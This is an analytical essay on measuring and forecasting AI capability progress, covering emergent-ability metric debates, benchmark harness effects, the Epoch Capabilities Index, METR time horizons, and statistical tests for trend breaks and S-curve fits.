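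"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, which uses 39 preferred metrics. At most 5 of these showed possible emergence, according to a formula that compares the total change in score with the typical change between one model and the next. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives full credit if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise. This would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Rescoring the same model outputs with a different metric provides better evidence, because only the scoring changes.

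"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" similarly reanalyzes LaMDA's results on multiple-choice tasks. The jumps disappear when accuracy is replaced with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the right answer. Under this score, a model gets credit for being nearly right. The paper also creates apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

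### Jumps that remain under a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric explained the jumps and found that it did so only in part. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss improved while its scores were still at chance, as the metric argument predicts. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at the point where the score rose sharply. Metrics that give partial credit showed jumps as well. Schaeffer and colleagues would answer that some of those metrics, including ROUGE, are also nonlinear.

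*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that smooth metrics can also mislead. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model appears much better, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore reflect less overconfidence and hide the point at which a model starts to tell right answers from wrong ones.

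Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such abilities appear at a tipping point in the loss, and that this tipping point remains even with continuous metrics. On this account, a score can jump while loss stays on trend because the relationship between loss and score changes at that point, not because of the choice of metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes that the jumps vanish, listing modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation from French and from phonetic spelling as tasks where discontinuities remain.

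More recent evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied Pythia, a set of open models with saved copies from throughout their training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump alone would not settle whether the model changed abruptly, because a probability can look flat near zero while its logarithm climbs steadily. But it coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, most of the missing ability appeared.

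The choice of metric explains the jumps in long arithmetic answers very well, and probably many others, but some abilities do appear abruptly. One way to tell these cases apart is to rescore the same outputs with partial credit and with the log-probability of the correct answer. If the jump disappears, the underlying performance was on trend. If it remains, the model has probably learned something its predecessors had not, although this could still be the result of luck.

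### Equal models that differ by chance

Before training, a random number called the seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that could do the longer sums and models that could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped, while the share of successful models and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually.

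The researchers found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training these models from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they made 80 copies of a version with 0.5 billion weights, reset the last layers of each copy to random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% (the score for guessing) or above. When the questions made up more than 20% of the mix, every copy scored around 25% or better. The larger version, with 1.5 billion weights, showed no such split at 10%.

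The copies near 0% lacked the basic skill of answering in the multiple-choice format. However, the two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers, so the cut-off in the accuracy score had not created them. But the loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump across copies, so a developer watching only that loss could not have told which copies had the skill.

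Suppose a model with some skill scores 80 on a test and a model without it scores 0. If the chance of acquiring the skill is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes, the average score rises from 16 to 40 to 64. A developer who trains only one model of each size doesn't see those averages. The scores might be 0, 0 and 80, which looks like a breakthrough at the largest size, or 0, 80 and 0, which looks like a breakthrough followed by a collapse. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the probability that a model acquires the skill and the performance of the models that do.

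The Pythia models show that this kind of luck matters less as models grow. Baherwani and colleagues had ten seeds for each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated sequence, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. A frontier model is therefore unlikely to miss an easy skill by chance, but it may be at the threshold for a hard one, and developers don't repeat frontier training runs with ten seeds to check.

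Researchers can sometimes predict a jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual training runs would acquire a skill by watching for internal changes known to precede it. With the rule fixed in advance, the predicted intervals contained the actual time in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different language, without false alarms. A simpler version of the rule, tested on a language designed to mislead it, gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not acquire the skill. So far, the method works only for small models and for skills whose mechanism researchers already understand.

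### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice, so the ten-step argument does not apply, but scores on multiple-choice tests are still hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

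The calculation of a multiple-choice score starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, that log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the answer choices. After that step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

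Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and there are three other options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly among them, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all falls on one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. Predicting accuracy therefore requires a forecast for each wrong option on each question, and the errors do not cancel out over a whole test. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options, so a metric that removes a jump does not necessarily make the score predictable.

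### How often forecasts of scores succeed

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose results others had cited as evidence of predictable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough as loss fell for a simple formula to fit. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

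Small changes to the experiment could alter the pattern. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure loss on a common text. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one set of training data appeared better when that text was web pages, and another appeared better when it was code. The paper also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three of them scaled differently in each. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer options.

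Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results by skipping the loss altogether. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights, they fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

where *Q* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the same form as in the ten-step example. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They argue that the two-step method is less accurate because the errors from each step compound.

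The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. The formula can therefore project a rise that has already begun, but it has not been shown to predict where one will begin. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had a similar limit. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI extrapolated the average success rate from models with a thousandth of the compute, but performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

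These errors suggest a rough threshold for benchmark scores, similar to the 1% threshold for loss. A residual below about 5 points on one benchmark is weak evidence of a break, even with a fixed recipe and less than a tenfold extrapolation. The threshold should be higher for models from different companies, which differ in far more than compute.

### Jumps that come from the test

A score can also jump because researchers changed the test, for example by changing the prompt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models' ability to add large numbers improved sharply, rather than gradually with scale, once researchers prompted them to work step by step. An analyst who compared a new model prompted this way with old models that had to answer at once would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the prompt.

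Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can produce the same illusion. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which is also the source of many benchmarks. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has learned to solve a problem or memorised the answer. In a 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, one of the five model families, INCITE, did not quite fit the pattern of the others, and they suspected contamination. The best check is a new set of questions of equal difficulty, written after the model's training ended. If the model's lead shrinks on the new questions while older models' scores hold steady, contamination is the likely reason.

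The software that connects a model to a test, called a *harness*, can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported both that score and one of 62.7%.

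The difference lies in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, adapted to OpenAI's system, also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting that can be compared:

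| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points on the standard harness but made almost no difference on the adapted one. Keeping the reasoning also made the test cheaper. The best score cost about $19,000 on the adapted harness and $26,000 on the standard one.

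Both scores are valid. The standard harness makes it easier to compare companies, while the adapted one is closer to how customers can use the model. In July 2026, after a similar dispute about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet explained which test setups he considers fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer, provided the tester states the settings and the cost, but not a harness built for the benchmark. Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with retained reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so which company was ahead depended on the harness.

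Measuring the jump from Sol to Astra requires using the same harness for both models. The gain is about 55 points on the standard harness and about 60 with retained reasoning, assuming neither setup changed much between July and September. Comparing Sol's official score with Astra's headline score gives a gain of 92 points, more than a third of which comes from the harness.

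## Testing whether progress over time has left its trend

A single benchmark can rarely show whether progress has changed pace over several years, because old models score near zero on a hard test and new ones score near 100% on an easy one. Researchers who study trends over time therefore prefer scales with no upper limit, chiefly the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. Both are estimates from a statistical model, and their errors are largest for the newest AI models, which matter most when testing for a break.

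### How the ECI works

The ECI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability, its ECI, and *b* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope *a* sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

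Epoch AI can't observe θ, *a* or *b* directly, so it estimates them together from a large table of benchmark scores. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models scored on both. Adding the same constant to every θ and *b* doesn't change the expected scores, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

New results can change the estimates for old models. In a table with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and GPT-5.2 at 152.03. Its September 2026 table put them at 153.06 and 153.31, reversing their order. An analyst who mixes scores from different tables can find a residual of a point or two that comes only from the change in estimates.

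A new model's ability can be estimated precisely only if there are enough tests near its level. Suppose a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope has 100 questions. For a model at the benchmark's difficulty, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1 ECI point. For a model 20 points above it, which should score 98.5%, the standard error is about 4 points, because a few careless mistakes lower the score as much as a large drop in ability would. Harder benchmarks are of limited help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, notes that few models have done well on the newest ones, so their difficulty is uncertain and probably overestimated.

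### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

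probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty, but here the difficulty comes from human completion times rather than other models' scores.

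A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than completing half its attempts at each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

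Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to test on people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 got a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If a model completes nearly every task, its success rate never falls to 50% within the set, so its horizon is extrapolated beyond the longest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

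The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the individual scores. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. These changes lowered the horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, raised GPT-5's by 55%, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. From the first version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 26-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones. A chart that combined the old estimate for that version of GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would show 40-fold growth, which is wrong for both sets of tasks.

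### A prediction interval for the next model

Once the scores are in hand, the simplest test is to fit a straight line to earlier models, extend it to the new model's release date, and ask how far from the line an ordinary model could fall. For time horizons, the analyst fits the line to the logarithm. The usual formula is

ŷ ± T · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where ŷ is the line's value at the new date *t\**, *n* is the number of earlier models, *tᵢ* are their release dates and *t̄* is the average of those dates. The typical residual *s* is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2. *T* comes from Student's *t* distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and it is larger for small samples because *s* is itself uncertain.

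Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line, and 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the new date is from the old ones. A common mistake is to leave out the 1, which gives a confidence interval for the line itself. That interval is much narrower, and ordinary models will regularly fall outside it.

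In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, for example, thirteen reasoning models (trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering) set a new best score when they came out. A least-squares line through their scores rises by 14.2 points a year.

| Model | Released | ECI | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.66 |
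| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 141.02 | +1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | 145.06 | −0.43 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.68 | +1.38 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 147.82 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 154.07 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 154.96 | +0.11 |
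| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 157.14 | −0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 158.23 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |

The residuals give *s* = 1.16. On 3 September 2026, the trend line is at 165.3. Multiplying *s* by √(1 + 0.08 + 0.29), or 1.17, gives a standard error of 1.35 points for a prediction. With 11 degrees of freedom, *T* is 1.80 for a 90% interval and 2.20 for a 95% interval, so the upper limits are 2.4 and 3.0 points above the line.

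Epoch AI draws a wider band because it also allows for errors in the scores. It recalculated the whole index on 500 resampled versions of the data, fitted a line to each, and combined the 500 predictive distributions:

F(ECI | t) = (1/500) · Σ F_ν((ECI − p − q·t)/s)

Here *p*, *q* and *s* are the intercept, slope and typical residual of each fitted line, and F_ν is the cumulative Student's *t* distribution with that line's degrees of freedom, ν. The 90% band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined distribution.

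| Interval | Lead over the line | Score needed | Lead in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, 90% | 2.4 | 167.7 | 2.1 |
| Simple formula, 95% | 3.0 | 168.3 | 2.5 |
| Epoch's band, 90% | 5.5 | 170.8 | 4.7 |

The scores explain the large gap between the methods. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about 2 points, yet the thirteen models scatter around the line by only 1.16 points, so neighbouring models must share much of the error. If the index's difficulty estimate for a hard benchmark is wrong, the scores of all the leading models shift up or down together. This tilts the line without adding scatter, and the simple formula cannot detect it. A lead of 3 to 5.5 points is a good reason to examine the new model's results benchmark by benchmark, but a weak basis for announcing a break.

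The risk of a false alarm also grows with each model tested. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that an ordinary model lands above it. With seven new records a year, about the recent rate, the chance of at least one such alarm in a year is 30%. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.33 points above a line through the eleven earlier models in the table, just over the simple 90% limit of 2.27. Claude Fable 5, seven weeks later, was only 1.4 points above the same line.

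### What counting only record-setters does to the fit

Each of the thirteen models in the fit was included because it beat every earlier model. This rule keeps weak and specialised models from lowering the line, but it also favours models with lucky scores over equally good models with unlucky ones. A record-setter cannot be far below the line, because it has to beat the previous best. The measured scatter is therefore smaller than the scatter of flagship models in general, so the prediction interval is too narrow for a flagship chosen without regard to its score.

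A fit to record scores doesn't register a period without new records. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.06 and 161.59. Both were about two points below the line, but neither set a record, so the fit excludes them. By early September the line was 2.8 points above the best score of any model, but this gap doesn't appear in the thirteen residuals. The opposite problem arises when companies release models more often. Each small improvement becomes a new data point, so a busy period influences the line more than a quiet one of the same length.

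An analyst can check for these effects by repeating the fit with a different rule for choosing models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four rules. One kept only record-setters, and another took the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record. The other two replaced the models with daily values, either holding the best score constant until the next record or drawing a straight line between consecutive records. The straight line prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

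### A line with a bend

A prediction interval tests one model. To test for a lasting change of pace, researchers fit a line that can bend once:

y = p + q·t + r·max(0, t − τ)

The trend bends at date *τ*, called the breakpoint. Before the breakpoint, the last term is zero and the score rises by *q* a year. After it, the score rises by *q* + *r* a year. The *slope ratio*, (*q* + *r*)/*q*, is the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 1 means the rate did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

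Epoch AI fitted this line to 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for τ, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. To measure the uncertainty, Epoch resampled the data and repeated the whole procedure. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

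A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since it can set *r* to zero. Researchers therefore penalise the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion does this with

BIC = n · ln(SSE/n) + k · ln n

where SSE is the sum of squared residuals, *n* the number of observations and *k* the number of parameters. Lower is better. The straight line has two parameters. The bent one has four, because τ counts as well as *r*. With 17 models, each parameter costs ln 17, or 2.8. A related measure, the Akaike criterion (AIC), charges 2 per parameter whatever the size of the sample.

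In Epoch's analysis, adding a bend to the trend line lowered BIC from 50.4 to 47.0 and AIC from 48.8 to 43.6, which implies that the bend removed about 42% of the straight line's squared error. The fall in BIC corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data are about six times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets. This is fairly good evidence of an acceleration, but well short of proof. The comparison also left out smooth curves, which could fit a gradual speed-up without a breakpoint.

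The April 2024 date does not by itself show that the acceleration had a cause earlier than OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which were released that September. The formula requires the two pieces to meet. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a faster rate, the best continuous line would have to bend before the jump to reach the higher level in time. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and other models, fitted in September 2026, show the size of this effect. They are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out and, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024.

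### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

A researcher who tries every date as the breakpoint and reports the best one is more likely to find a false break than one who names the date in advance, because random scatter nearly always makes some date look good. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so testing 5,000 dates is equivalent to running far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but more than one.

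For Epoch's 17 models, a standard test that treats the break date of 8 April 2024 as fixed in advance gives a probability of about 0.7% that a bend this large would arise by chance. That figure is too low because the date came from the same data. BIC has a milder version of this problem. It penalizes the break date τ like any other parameter, but searching over dates may add more flexibility than an ordinary parameter does.

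The slope ratio is just as sensitive. For the thirteen reasoning models in the table, we can fit one line to the models up to a breakpoint and another to the models from that point on. If the breakpoint is o3, the slopes are 15.6 and 14.5 points a year, and the ratio of 0.93 suggests a slight slowdown. If it is GPT-5 Pro, the slopes are 12.7 and 18.3, and the ratio of 1.45 suggests a marked acceleration. GPT-5 Pro has the lowest residual in the table, so a line that ends there is too flat and one that starts there is too steep. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview also vary with the breakpoint, from 1.86 to 4.28.

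*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured how often such a search goes wrong. It simulated histories of AI progress, generated benchmark scores from them, estimated capabilities from the scores, and looked for the best breakpoint. An acceleration counted as detected when the slope ratio passed a threshold. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months. But in histories with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one year in five had a real doubling and the method always detected it, 60% of its detections would still be false.

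To correct for this, an analyst can use the same simulation to generate many histories from a straight line with realistic scatter, run the full search on each, and see how often the slope ratio exceeds the one in the real data. That share is a valid probability because each simulated search allowed the same choice of breakpoints. A breakpoint that comes from outside the scores, such as the release of the first reasoning model, is better still, as long as the analyst chose it before looking at the trend.

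### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Another safeguard is to test a curve on data that was not used to fit it. Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough application of this idea to AI progress. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. For the two new indices, Epoch applied the same kind of formula as for the ECI, but to individual questions or tasks. On each measure, it compared eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. *y* is the score, *t* is time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

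| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Piecewise line | straight, or with one breakpoint if BIC favours it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

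The hyperbola becomes infinite at the date *t₀*, so it represents runaway acceleration. The time-horizon scores are logarithms, so a straight line already means the time horizon is growing exponentially.

The researchers fitted each curve to an early part of the record (up to June 2024 for the ECI) and measured how well it predicted later models. They then added one observation at a time, refitting and measuring again, until the data ran out. Their main measure, chosen beforehand, was the typical error on models released within the next six months. They also checked whether the ranking of the curves stayed the same when they removed any one observation or, in the daily versions, any continuous tenth of the record.

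The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. The reasoning split predicted best across these three measures. It implied a one-time jump and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure, so the study could not determine a growth rate or rule out a smooth acceleration. The general conclusions held under all four rules for choosing models.

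Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The researchers suggested this may be because WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their recent training on such conditions. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

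*WeirdML Time Horizons* converted results on the same benchmark into human working time and found steady growth from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. Its figures may show a level shift without a slope change. The time horizon rose from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview in September, then doubled about every six and a half months up to Opus 4.6. A single steady trend is an equally reasonable reading, because the error bars are as wide as 4 to 51 minutes for GPT-4.

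The April study has other limits, which its researchers stated. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up. The division into reasoning and other models is also imprecise, because in the same few months developers increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used to produce answers.

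Testing on later data does not remove every advantage of hindsight. The researchers already knew in April 2026 that scores had risen quickly after o1, so a split at reasoning models was an obvious candidate. Models released after the study provide a cleaner test, and their scores show that the faster trend has continued. A line through the reasoning models released before the study predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5. Their actual scores were slightly higher, at 161.7 and 162.5. The line through the non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, reaches only 144.

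Epoch AI's September analysis estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6, a slope ratio of about 2.2. It fitted the line for the other models to ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and classed every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Reasoning models started 4.7 points ahead, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate, so they brought both a level shift and a slope change. Explaining why they progressed faster requires information about compute and training as well as scores.

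Time horizons show a similar pattern. METR's first report, in March 2025, suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says this was based on only six data points and describes METR's 2026 update as confirmation. The doubling time from 2024 onwards was 109 days on METR's old tasks and 89 on the new ones, compared with 196 for the whole period since 2019. The acceleration therefore appears on the old tasks too, although the new ones make it look larger.

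The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon may be weaker evidence than it appears. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks and models shape each other, so a common measurement artefact could explain the 2024 acceleration in both. WeirdML lends this objection some support. But such an artefact would have to raise scores on many different tests for two years, and it is more likely that models did improve faster at the kinds of work these tests contain. How far that extends to other work remains uncertain.

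### The S-curve alternative

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

h = γ · σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon in minutes, *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where σ equals one half, and slows afterward. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had reported that the inflection point of an S-curve would be far in the future.

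METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by a tenth counts 36 times as much as missing GPT-4's 5 minutes by half. Their S-curve therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but it had been fitted to minimise that quantity, and Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

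A curve of this shape has a ceiling at twice its value at the inflection point. Of the 15 models, the nearest on either side of the inflection date were o3, at 91 minutes, and Grok 4, at 110, so the ceiling should be between 3 and 3.7 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025 but not among the 15 models, was already 4.8 hours, though with an interval wide enough to include lower values. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. This is too far above the ceiling for the single S-curve to be right, even allowing for the shortage of long tasks.

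The same researchers proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as a base capability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

In their fit, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. They also proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can look exponential for a long time and then level off after the last one. On this view, reasoning replaced pre-training as the source of growth, and growth will stop unless there is another breakthrough. The combined model closely matches METR's trend until about July 2026, then levels off.

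The evidence so far is against the forecast that growth will level off. Opus 4.6 was well above METR's long-run trend months before the two forecasts diverge, so it was well above this forecast too. The levelling-off is hard to test on the time horizon, given METR's 16-hour warning. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* suggests that METR may be unable to tell whether the following year's models have horizons above, say, 200 hours, because many of the newer measures of capability would not be in human hours. Other benchmarks show no plateau. For instance, GPT-6 Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, after growth should have begun to slow under this forecast.

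Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They are right that such forecasts are fragile, and METR's explanation of why it does not fit S-curves supports them. The left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so before growth begins to slow, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit to the data so far therefore cannot show that exponential growth will continue.

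## How more compute puts a model above the trend

Trend lines fitted to release dates depend on computing power, even though they contain no term for it. Scores have risen steadily partly because developers have enlarged their training runs at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A model trained with much more compute than this growth rate predicts should score above the trend over time but on the trend over compute.

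### A run five times larger than expected

Suppose a tenfold rise in compute adds 10 points to an index, and the best score on the index rises by 14 points a year. A model with five times the compute expected for its release date then scores 10 × log₁₀(5), or 7 points, above the trend over time, which puts it half a year ahead.

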